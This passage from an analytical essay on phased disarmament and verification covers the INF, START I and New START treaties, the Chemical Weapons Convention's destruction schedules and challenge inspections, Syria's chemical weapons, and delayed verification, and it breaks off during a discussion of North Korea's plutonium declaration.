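The more dependable remedy is to make the benefits continue after the cuts are complete. Both states still have something to lose if a limit stays in force after the last missile is eliminated, or if inspections continue for years. Each state's ability to rebuild its forces if the other cheats has the same effect, but it also makes the cuts easier to reverse.

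### Near zero

A hundred hidden missiles matter little to a state that openly keeps 1,000, because they enlarge its force by only a tenth, but they double the force of a state that openly keeps 100. If both sides are supposed to have none, the side that cheats is the only one with missiles.

To allow for this, the illustration can make a hidden missile worth more as the declared forces shrink: 1 when each side has 1,000 missiles, 2 when each has 500, and 10 when each has 100. With v and d as before, the largest safe step is always 18% of what remains, so the first three steps are 180, 148 and 121 missiles. It takes 12 steps to get below 100 missiles, when a safe step is only about 17, and the schedule never quite reaches zero.

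In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), Lockwood and Thomas studied games in which no player can take back a cooperative step. They found that cooperation grows gradually and, if the payoffs change smoothly, levels off short of the best outcome.

Instead of taking ever smaller steps, states can agree to stricter inspections. If inspectors can prevent a cheating state from keeping half of what it tries to hide, they halve its gain and double the size of the safe step. Two states that want to eliminate a weapon entirely therefore need their best inspections at the end, when each remaining weapon matters most.

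### Control first or disarmament first

Parties that divide a commitment into steps must still decide which step comes first. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, a board of American consultants warned in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that inspections would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy as they liked. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan based largely on the report. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere and inspect the rest. The United States would wait until this system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

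A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out international control later.

Each proposal put most of the early risk on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could reliably tell whether the Soviets were building any. Baruch proposed introducing controls in stages, but matched cuts were impossible because the Soviet Union had no bombs to cut. It could offer only access and information, which it couldn't take back if the deal failed, whereas the Americans would still have known how to make bombs.

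The Commission went on debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union got its own bomb. Stalin had given the bomb project the highest priority since 1945, so he probably would not have accepted any order of steps that stopped it.

By 1961 both sides had large arsenals, and the dispute had narrowed. On September 20 John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, issued a joint statement of principles for negotiations on complete disarmament. Disarmament would proceed in stages with fixed time limits, and no state was to gain a military advantage at any stage. Each new stage could begin only after a review found that the parties had carried out and verified the previous one, and that any extra verification needed for the next was ready.

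McCloy and Zorin couldn't agree on a sentence that would have extended verification to the weapons each side kept, as well as those it destroyed. McCloy wanted it included. Zorin replied that his government accepted control over disarmament but not control over armaments, which he equated with espionage. McCloy dropped the sentence to save the statement, but stated in writing that the United States still held to it.

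Suppose that A declares 1,000 missiles and burns 100 of them in front of B's inspectors. The inspectors know that 100 missiles are gone, but not whether A has 900 left or 1,200. To find out, they would have to visit the bases, and then B would know where to aim. Both governments therefore had reasonable concerns. A count of the remaining missiles is most dangerous to A early on, when it has the most targets to hide, and most useful to B late, when a hidden stock would matter most. This supports expanding inspection step by step, as the Soviet Union itself had proposed in 1959, but it leaves B unable to check A's starting total until much of the disarmament is over.

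### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty followed the American view of what to inspect, since its inspectors counted the missiles still at bases as well as those being destroyed. The treaty text at the Reagan Library also shows that a schedule can do much more than set deadlines.

Production and flight tests of the banned missiles had to stop on the first day. Within 90 days, long before the deadline for destroying the shorter-range missiles, each side had to take the deployed ones and all their launchers out of service and move them to elimination sites. The sites for missiles had to be at least 1,000 kilometres from those for launchers. A government that changed its mind in the sixth month would have had to bring them back together over that distance, where the other side's satellites could observe the move.

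The intermediate-range missiles had to leave their deployment areas in complete military units, such as a Soviet SS-20 regiment or an American Pershing II battery. This made the withdrawals easier to follow, because the departure of a whole regiment is easier to detect than that of a single missile. After the first phase, each side could keep enough missiles to carry 200 warheads but could deploy only enough to carry 180. Ballistic missiles, which reach their targets in minutes, could not make up a larger share of each side's remaining missiles than they had in November 1987. In practice this rule constrained only the United States, because the existing Soviet types were all ballistic. Without it, the Americans could have scrapped their slower cruise missiles first and kept the Pershings until the end.

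The destruction followed a set routine. The owner gave at least 30 days' notice, and an inspector recorded the type and number of items immediately before work began. For a Pershing II, workers burned or blew up the rocket stages, crushed the front section, and cut the launcher in two away from its joints. A representative of each side then signed a confirmation. During the first six months, each side could also get rid of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by firing them.

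The two countries had destroyed all the missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Equal ceilings can require very unequal cuts, which a state may accept if it cares more about both sides' final force levels than about who gives up more.

The final step, from 200 warheads to none in seven months, could be large even if small forces generally call for small steps, because each country still had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. A few dozen hidden SS-20s would have changed the balance much less than they would in a world without other nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty is therefore good evidence that two rivals can eliminate one class of weapon in steps, but it provides little evidence about eliminating nuclear weapons altogether.

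The benefits also continued after the last step. The ban had no end date, and the yearly inspections ran until 2001, ten years after the deadline for the last missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty in every annual report from 2014 to 2018. By then the United States had no remaining cuts to withhold. It could protest, threaten to build missiles of its own, or leave the treaty on six months' notice.

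### START I

The 1979 SALT II treaty had contained one small step, from 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but the United States never ratified it. START I, which George Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had three larger ones. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. It set these ceilings for each side:

| Deadline, in months after the treaty took effect | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | Warheads | Warheads on missiles only |
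|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 60 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 84 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

The steps grew larger over time. The warhead ceiling fell by 1,200 (13%) in the second phase and by 1,950 (25%) in the third. Leaving the largest cut until last was less risky than it would be in a reduction to zero, because 100 hidden warheads would have added less than 2% to a total of 6,000. Starting smaller also gave the two sides five years of experience with each other's inspectors before the largest cut.

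Equal ceilings at each deadline kept either side from falling far behind the other by the end of a phase, but they didn't control what happened between deadlines. The Soviet Union accepted more frequent deadlines for the weapon that worried the Americans most, its heaviest missile, the SS-18. According to FAS's *START* (1991), it promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers every year for seven years. That came to 154, half of its SS-18 launchers. Yearly deadlines gave the United States seven chances to notice a shortfall, compared with three under the main schedule.

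The warhead totals came partly from counting rules. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile of a given type, and ten to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, regardless of how many they carried. The rules made the ceilings easier to check, but the official total could differ from the real one.

Inspectors could check the initial declarations and later updates, count the warheads on a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more than its official number, and visit suspect sites to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. They could also return to closed facilities to check that they were still closed, and watch the gates of factories that made mobile missiles. Most of these measures covered weapons that the two sides were keeping, which Zorin had refused to open to inspection in 1961.

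START I also let either side lawfully pause some of its obligations by declaring an "operational dispersal", in which it spread out its missiles, submarines and bombers as it might in a crisis. During the dispersal, that side could suspend inspections, most notifications and its own eliminations. The treaty did not limit how long or how often a side could do this, but inspections had to be possible again four days after it gave notice that the dispersal was over. A cheating state could have misused the rule to shut inspectors out, but hardly without being noticed. The rule also gave an honest state in a real crisis an alternative to leaving the treaty.

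The treaty took effect only in December 1994, so its last deadline fell in December 2001. By then the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over its obligations. A ten-year wait for the final result is a real drawback of phasing, because a new government might have lost interest at any point, though none did. The preamble to the treaty that followed states that all five countries had implemented START I and achieved its reductions. That statement is more credible than diplomatic preambles usually are, because the United States and Russia had each spent years inspecting the other before they signed.

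### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed that treaty, New START, in April 2010. The text in NTI's *New START Treaty* limits each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side had seven years to reach these limits after the treaty took effect on February 5, 2011. The treaty set no interim ceilings, so a party could lawfully have left all its cuts to the last months.

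This was less risky than it sounds, because the whole reduction was modest. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit about 30% below the 2,200 allowed by a 2002 treaty. That cut of 650 is a third of what START I required in its last phase alone, although the treaties counted warheads differently. In effect, New START was one step in a longer series, and its preamble describes the reduction of nuclear arms as a "step-by-step process".

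Regular information also served some of the same purpose as the interim ceilings in START I. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides exchanged a complete database every six months, and each could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were at missile, submarine and bomber bases, where inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The other eight were mostly at sites that held out-of-service weapons or where the host had converted or destroyed weapons. If one side had made no progress by 2016, the other would have known, even though this would not have been a violation.

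Both countries met the deadline of February 5, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The United States had made some of its cuts by modifying submarine launchers and B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russia questioned whether the changes were good enough. Russia later made resolving this a condition for extending the treaty, then dropped the condition. In 2021 the two presidents agreed to the one extension the treaty allowed, which moved the expiry date to February 5, 2026.

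New START inspections first stopped because of COVID-19. *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* (Ifft, 2026) recounts that Russia refused to resume them when the United States was ready. President Putin announced a suspension in February 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia would keep to the numerical limits and continue announcing missile launches under an older agreement, but it would allow no inspections, provide no treaty data and attend no meetings of the joint commission. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" because New START, unlike START I, which allowed a pause during dispersals, had no provision for one. The United States then withheld its own six-monthly data.

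Withholding data was the kind of measured response that Schelling argues for, but it put little pressure on Russia. The cuts had ended five years earlier, so the United States had no further reductions to hold back, and it wasn't ready to abandon the limits. Withholding data also didn't bring the inspectors back, and without inspections the United States was losing the means to tell whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Ifft reports that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance and had a "concern" about the warhead limit, although it did not find that Russia had violated that limit.

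The timing of Russia's suspension doesn't fit very well with unravelling, in which cooperation fails as a known end date approaches. Russia gave American support for Ukraine as its reason and promised to keep the limits until the end date. Under the model, a state with nothing left to lose would do the opposite.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States had not answered by February 5, 2026, when the treaty ended, and said it would seek a new and better agreement instead (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Neither country was then bound by any limit on its long-range nuclear forces (Faulconbridge and Trevelyan (2026), in *New START nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*).

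The Russian offer would have been a very small step. Either side could have withdrawn with few consequences, and without inspections the arrangement would have provided little evidence of good faith. It would still have kept a ceiling in place while the two sides talked. Shortly before New START expired, Ifft wrote that the simplest solution would be an agreement to keep observing the treaty's main provisions.

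For the longer term, Ifft suggests small steps on the warheads that states keep in storage, whose number no treaty has ever limited. During Trump's first term, American and Russian negotiators tentatively agreed to freeze all their warheads for a year, but they couldn't agree on verification. Ifft would begin by having each state declare the size of its stockpile, without intrusive monitoring, and then report changes from time to time. Once both were comfortable with that, they would also declare the types of weapons and their locations, and only later add a system for checking them. The first declarations would be easy to falsify, but each later step would make a false total harder to maintain, for the reasons Baker gives.

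No such talks had begun by August 2026, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue on the subject and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reported that in October the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent negotiations, and that Trump said he was open to discussing disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping if the three met at a summit in China in November. Equal ceilings like those in START would be harder to use if China took part, because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Beijing has said it is too early for it to join such talks while this gap remains.

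## The Chemical Weapons Convention: staged destruction and delayed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires any party that has them to destroy them all. A small hidden stock matters most once the other parties have none. States began signing the convention in January 1993, and it took effect on April 29, 1997. The United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, both ratified it that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) counts 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

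### The order of destruction

A state that joins the Convention has 30 days to declare its weapons. Under Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex (OPCW, *A. Declarations*), which covers existing stocks, the declaration must give the coordinates of every storage site, a map of its bunkers, and the type, number and weight of everything inside. The Annex divides the weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons made from chemicals on the treaty's most restricted list, which includes mustard gas and nerve agents such as sarin. Category 2 covers weapons made from any other chemical, and Category 3 covers empty shells and other equipment.

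For Categories 2 and 3, a state must start within a year, destroy equal amounts each year and finish within five years. For Category 1, it must finish testing its first destruction plant within two years, then destroy at least 1% of the stock by the end of year three, 20% by year five, 45% by year seven and all of it by year ten.

An earlier draft demanded more in the first years. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a version in which each state would destroy at least a ninth of its stock in each of nine yearly periods, starting no later than the end of the first year. If a state kept to the minimum in each version, it would have destroyed these shares:

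| Years after the treaty took effect | 1989 draft | Final treaty (Category 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 20% |
| 7 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The final treaty leaves more than half of the destruction for the last three years, probably for practical reasons. In 1989 the Soviet Union had no plant for destroying chemical weapons, and the Annex lists gaining experience gradually as one of its aims.

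Another aim is "undiminished security during the destruction period", meaning that joining the treaty should not make a state less safe while stockpiles are being destroyed. The Annex also endorses the principle of "levelling out", under which large stockpiles shrink to the size of small ones before all go to zero. But the Annex's required percentages don't achieve this. If one state starts with 30,000 tonnes and another with 1,000, and both destroy only the minimum, they have 16,500 and 550 tonnes left after seven years. The larger stockpile is still 30 times the smaller one, although the gap in tonnes has almost halved.

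Because each state destroys a percentage of its own stock, states don't have to compare stockpiles or agree on how much mustard gas is equivalent to a tonne of sarin. China had proposed weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and Belgium wanted to convert all lethal chemicals into an equivalent weight of mustard gas. Mongolia objected that such conversions would be hard to apply. However, percentage targets allow a state to meet its early deadlines by destroying the Category 1 weapons it values least.

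OPCW inspectors check the declaration soon after the state submits it. They then visit the storage sites on 48 hours' notice and use instruments to detect any removal of weapons. They have the right to be present whenever a destruction plant is working, and they follow the weapons from delivery to the crushing or cutting of the metal parts. Under the 1989 draft, if the state and the inspectorate hadn't agreed on detailed arrangements for a storage site, inspectors would stay there continuously until the two sides agreed, so the state would gain no privacy by prolonging the talks.

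### France's security stocks

Negotiators in Geneva had argued about undiminished security for years before they wrote it into the Annex. In early 1989 the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the UN forum for the talks, still listed it as a working-group subject. France had raised the problem most forcefully in its *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987).

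According to Peace Magazine's *Preventing Chemical Warfare*, the French ambassador, Pierre Morel, warned that the transition could be unbalanced because countries had unequal stocks. France thought that a stock had to be about 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes to matter militarily. If the state with 1,000 tonnes in the example above destroyed a ninth each year, it would fall below that threshold in the first year. The state with 30,000 tonnes would still have more than 3,000 a year before the end, so for most of the decade only the larger power would have a useful chemical arsenal.

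France proposed a temporary exception to the ban:

- Any party could keep or acquire a "security stock" of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes.
- It could produce the stock at one factory, under international inspection.
- It could store the stock at up to five undeclared places. A sealed envelope would give their locations, and inspectors could open it only if they needed to visit.
- It would destroy the stock in the last two years of the ten.

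The French argued that these stocks would deter cheats and states outside the treaty, and make nervous governments more willing to join. Almost every other delegation disagreed. The negotiators had previously agreed that all production would stop as soon as the treaty took effect, but the French proposal would have allowed every member to make some chemical weapons. Bernauer mentions claims that 10 to 20 countries had chemical weapons besides the two superpowers. If 20 countries had each built a stock at the lower figure, they would have held 20,000 tonnes in total.

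Inspectors would have had a harder job too, because nerve gas at an undeclared site would no longer have been proof of a violation. Some observers also suspected that France was protecting an existing or planned stockpile of its own. France's defence plan for 1987 to 1992 included a chemical weapons capability.

President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988 and said that France had no chemical weapons. But the proposal had addressed a real problem, and West Germany and Italy had a better solution. The states with the largest stocks would first cut them to an agreed level over five years. The states with smaller stocks would start only after that, and all would then reduce to zero together. The superpowers preferred to equalize stocks in the eighth year. France eventually accepted that a balanced order of destruction, early warning of violations and help for the victims of an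 attack could together give enough protection.

A separate dispute concerned when states should disclose their storage sites. Until 1986 the Soviet Union wanted to reveal its sites gradually over the ten-year destruction period, each shortly before the weapons there were due to be destroyed. France continued to resist early disclosure after the Soviet Union gave way. Secrecy would have protected a small stock from attack, but it would have left the starting total unverified. The final treaty requires states to declare all locations at once.

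### The American two per cent

In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a different exception to the UN. The United States would destroy more than 80% of its chemical weapons stock while the treaty was still being negotiated if the Soviets made their own cuts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. The United States would reach 98% within eight years of the treaty taking effect if the Soviet Union joined, and would destroy the last 2% only when every state capable of making chemical weapons had also joined.

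Bernauer puts that 2% at roughly 500 to 800 tonnes, about half the size of a French security stock. It was meant to allow retaliation with chemical weapons if a non-member attacked with them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. The United States also argued that other states would have less reason to join if the superpowers had already destroyed all their chemical weapons.

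Any state that stayed out of the convention could stop the United States from ever finishing the destruction of its stockpile. Nobody had defined a "capable" state either, and a growing number of countries had chemical industries that could make the ingredients. The reserve was also unequal, since other members would have to give up all their chemical weapons while the United States waited. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Wiping the Slate Clean* blamed the reserve for helping to hold up the talks for about 20 months. Bernauer was also unimpressed by the larger cuts, since Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile and the United States was still producing new weapons.

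The Christian Science Monitor reported that only the Soviets endorsed the reserve, but Bernauer, writing at the end of 1989, says they had rejected the condition on the last 2%. The Soviets may have changed their position between the two accounts. In June 1990 the two governments signed an agreement to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, but it never took effect.

Bush gave up the reserve in May 1991. In a statement published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), he committed the country "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He proposed that members refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with states that stayed out, instead of keeping weapons until others joined. The final treaty includes restrictions of this kind, which were a better incentive than the reserve because they penalized the states that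 refused to join.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the United States should keep chemical munitions because outlaw nations would go on making their own. Some states did, but no state has since attacked American forces with chemical weapons, and the United States had other ways to retaliate. The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the United States did not need the munitions, since few governments had much reason to attempt one.

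### Twenty-six years instead of ten

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Both finished years behind the Annex's schedule:

| Share of Category 1 destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | On time | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

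The United States met the first three destruction targets before Russia did but finished almost six years after Russia. By early 2012 it had destroyed about 90% of its stock, and the remaining tenth took another 11 years. People living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky had opposed incinerators, and Congress ordered the army to find other methods. *Chemical Weapons Demilitarization Concept Plan*, an American document from around 1990, projected that the older stockpile would be destroyed by 1997, but warned that safety, environmental law and uncertain funding made it risky to go any faster. The Defense Department estimated the cost at $2.7 billion in 1988, but the final bill was around $40 billion.

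Russia's main problems were a lack of money and of plants to destroy the weapons. It began destroying its stockpile only in December 2002, and the United States and other countries paid for some of the work.

The Annex had allowed for limited delays. A state could ask for more time to meet an intermediate target, but the next target and the ten-year final deadline still applied. A state could also ask to extend the final deadline, but it then had to explain the delay, submit a new plan, report on its progress every 90 days and finish within 15 years. Both countries received the maximum extension, to April 2012, and neither met that deadline.

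The treaty didn't say what should happen when states missed the destruction deadline. In December 2011 the members voted 101 to 1 to let the late states continue destroying their weapons, provided that they set new completion dates and accepted more reporting. Iran, which cast the vote against, had better reason than most to insist on the deadline because Iraq had used poison gas on its troops in the 1980s, although its hostility to the United States probably mattered too.

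The delay does not seem to have harmed anyone's security. In April 2012 Russia still had about 15,000 tonnes and the United States less than 3,000, the kind of imbalance that had worried France. Neither country used its stock or, as far as is known, threatened to. Inspectors had counted the weapons and would probably have noticed any attempt to take back a useful quantity. Both countries also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few thousand tonnes of ageing nerve gas made little difference.

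The delay still exposed people living near the depots to the risk of leaks from old munitions for many more years than planned. A government in a serious crisis could also have expelled the inspectors and kept its remaining weapons. The good outcome is weaker evidence that a similar delay would be safe between two rivals on the edge of war, or for a weapon that gives a decisive advantage.

Undeclared weapons did more damage. On March 4, 2018, five months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same substance. Britain blamed Russian military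 intelligence, and Russia denied it. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who was responsible. Inspectors had watched the destruction of Russia's 40,000 declared tonnes, but this did not enable them to detect a few grams in an undeclared laboratory.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if it thinks the request is frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes.

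The timetable is in Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The clock starts when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport. These are the latest times the rules allow for an undeclared site when the host disputes the boundary:

| Hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
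| 0 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The inspectors go inside |
| 192 | The inspectors leave, unless the host agrees to a longer stay |

The 108-hour limit is the sum of two shorter ones. The host has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the boundary, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on exactly where it should run. If they can't agree, the host's version becomes final. But that version has to contain the whole area that the inspectors asked for, so the host can keep them further away for a while but can't exclude a building from the inspection.

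Suppose state B correctly suspects state A of keeping nerve gas bombs in a warehouse. A gets its notice at hour −12, and for the next 24 hours nobody is obliged to record what leaves. This is A's best chance to move the bombs if it has trucks ready, although a satellite might see them. From hour 12 departures must be recorded, but A may do the recording, so B can't be sure the record is accurate. From hour 36 the inspectors can photograph the traffic and ask to look inside departing trucks, but they can't search people or private cars as they leave. At that stage A would struggle to remove several hundred bombs, but an employee could still drive home with a notebook or a small bottle.

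The delays give the host time to protect things unrelated to chemical weapons. During the 12 hours' notice, it can arrange an escort and warn the site. While the two sides discuss the boundary, it can put away papers, cover equipment, and get a search warrant if its constitution requires one. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air and soil samples along a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary.

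Once the inspectors are inside, the host can still limit what they see. Under managed access, it can shroud equipment, switch off computers, and limit how many buildings the inspectors may choose to enter. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

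A production line is likely to leave evidence that survives five days. Workers can remove a reactor vessel in that time, but they will have trouble hiding the pipes and ventilation it needed, or cleaning every drain. Chemical traces can last much longer. Bernauer warns that the use of nerve agents is hard to prove unless someone analyses samples soon after an attack. Sarin does break down quickly, but British chemists found its breakdown products in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a 1988 air attack.

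Documents, small samples and any evidence that depends on catching people at work are easier to lose. Managed access also has the weakness that the host can insist that inspectors test samples only for the chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. The Novichok agents weren't on those lists until 2020, so before then such a test could have missed them at a laboratory that made them.

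The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the end of the inspection. If every step took the full time allowed, B would wait more than five weeks from the notice to the final report. B would hear much sooner from its own observer, who can travel with the team and stay in touch with B's embassy throughout.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called making such a request "uncharted territory". The requesting state has to name a place and give its reasons, which may expose an agent or reveal what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It may also respond with a request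 of its own. The threat of inspection alone may have discouraged some cheating, but it becomes less convincing the longer no state requests one.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus on August 21 and the United States threatened air strikes. The treaty's ten-year schedule had already run out, so the Executive Council set a special one. Syria had to disable its production equipment by November 1, 2013, send its most dangerous chemicals abroad by December 31, and eliminate its whole stock by mid-2014. This gave Syria nine months to finish during a civil war, while the United States and Russia had failed to destroy all of their own stocks in 15 years.

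The Syrian stock was much smaller, at about 1,300 tonnes, much of it unmixed ingredients. Syria disabled the equipment on time but missed the December deadline by months. The last declared chemicals left the port of Latakia on June 23, 2014, and by late August an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, had neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. As with Russia and the United States, the delay was visible. Inspectors knew how much remained in the country, and other governments could press Damascus to ship it.

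The gaps in Syria's declaration were harder to deal with. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine them. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, including traces of chemicals that Syria couldn't explain, and had resolved only seven. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, usually after inspectors had found something.

In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied responsibility. If the investigators were right, Syria had either kept some of its old stock or made more. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. Wasil and colleagues attribute the suspension to Syria's use of chemical weapons and its failure to comply with inspections.

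In the attack on Douma on April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto a residential building. Greengarden puts the toll at about 43 dead and more than 500 injured. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus a week later, but Syrian and Russian officials told them the area wasn't safe, and they didn't get to the site until April 21. That was much longer than the 108 hours allowed in a challenge inspection. The cylinder was still there, and samples from the building contained chlorine compounds. The OPCW eventually concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine. Syria and Russia rejected this, and two former OPCW inspectors publicly disputed how the organisation had handled the evidence. The two-week gap made the argument harder to settle because other people had controlled the site in the meantime.

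A challenge inspection would have set a deadline for access, but it might not have achieved much more. The Council's 2013 decision had already given inspectors the right to visit any site in Syria, and the government obstructed them anyway.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on December 8, 2024. Within days Israel bombed places where it suspected chemical weapons remained, and it may have destroyed evidence along with the weapons. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025, and his inspectors began work in March with the new government's help. The OPCW estimated that year that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Without Assad's officials obstructing them, inspectors could now look for documents and question people who had worked in the programme. But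 bombing and looting had already damaged some sites, so inspectors may never be able to correct the old declaration completely.

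## Delayed verification: checking after the fact

Under delayed verification, both sides accept a late check and the loss of some evidence because each expects to gain something from waiting. The long delay in inspecting Syria was different because nobody had agreed to it.

One reason to delay verification is that some secrets lose their value with time. A submarine's current position is very useful to an enemy, but it will be nearly useless next month. Other secrets can be removed by their owner. The shape of a bomb's uranium core gives away the design, but once the owner melts the core into an ingot, inspectors can weigh it without learning the design.

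Evidence loses its usefulness over time, so delaying verification helps only if the secret loses its value faster. Suppose a secret loses half its military value every year, while the evidence loses half its usefulness every five years. After three years, the secret keeps about 12% of its value and the evidence keeps about 66% of its usefulness. If the rates were reversed, the enemy would still get most of the secret's value, and the inspectors would get very little useful evidence.

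A weak state may also want to stay ambiguous until it has received something in return. If other governments are offering aid because they fear it has a bomb, it will lose their interest if it proves at the start that it has none. If it does have one and admits it early, it could lose the aid or even provoke an attack. But a state that keeps its bargaining chip until the end can refuse to hand it over or demand more in return, so the other side needs to hold back something valuable too.

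The third argument is that a late check can deter cheating from the first day, much as the possibility of an audit deters people from lying on a tax return. With g for the gain from cheating and d for the yearly discount, as before, let P be the cost of the punishment, p the chance that the check succeeds, and T the wait in years. The check deters cheating as long as:

g ≤ p × P × dᵀ

If g is 30, P is 100 and d is 0.9, an immediate check needs a 30% chance of success. A check after five years needs 51%, and one after ten years needs 86%. After twelve years, even a perfect check isn't enough. Fading evidence shortens the possible delay further. A check with a constant 90% chance of success can be delayed ten years, but one whose chance starts at 90% and falls by a tenth each year can be delayed only five.

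Even this understates the drawbacks of delay, because it treats the gain from a false claim as fixed. A state whose false claim goes undetected for ten years can collect aid, or watch its rival disarm, for that whole time. The officials who made the claim may have retired before anyone checks it.

### Late declarations, late inspections and late results

Suppose state A promises state B that it will always keep at least six of its ten missile submarines in port. It doesn't want B to know each week which ones are at sea. They could delay different parts of the process:

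- **Declaration:** A sends B its harbour records a year late. Until then A has made no claim, so it can find out what B already knows and write the records to fit.
- **Inspection:** A tells B each week how many submarines were in port, but B's inspectors see the harbour logs and camera footage a year later. A can't change its numbers, but it has a year to alter the evidence.
- **Results:** Neutral inspectors visit the harbour every week and tell B a year later what they found. The evidence is safe, but B has to trust the inspectors and A has to trust them not to leak.

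A sealed declaration would improve the first arrangement by committing A to its claim before B could read it. A might refuse the last arrangement, given how the CIA used the UN's inspectors in Iraq. B would then lose the only one of the three in which someone collects the evidence while it is fresh.

### North Korea's 90 grams

The best-known delayed inspection concerned North Korea's plutonium. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in 1985, but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, North Korea reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium that May, far too little for a bomb. It said it had obtained the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single round of reprocessing, the separation of plutonium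 from used reactor fuel.

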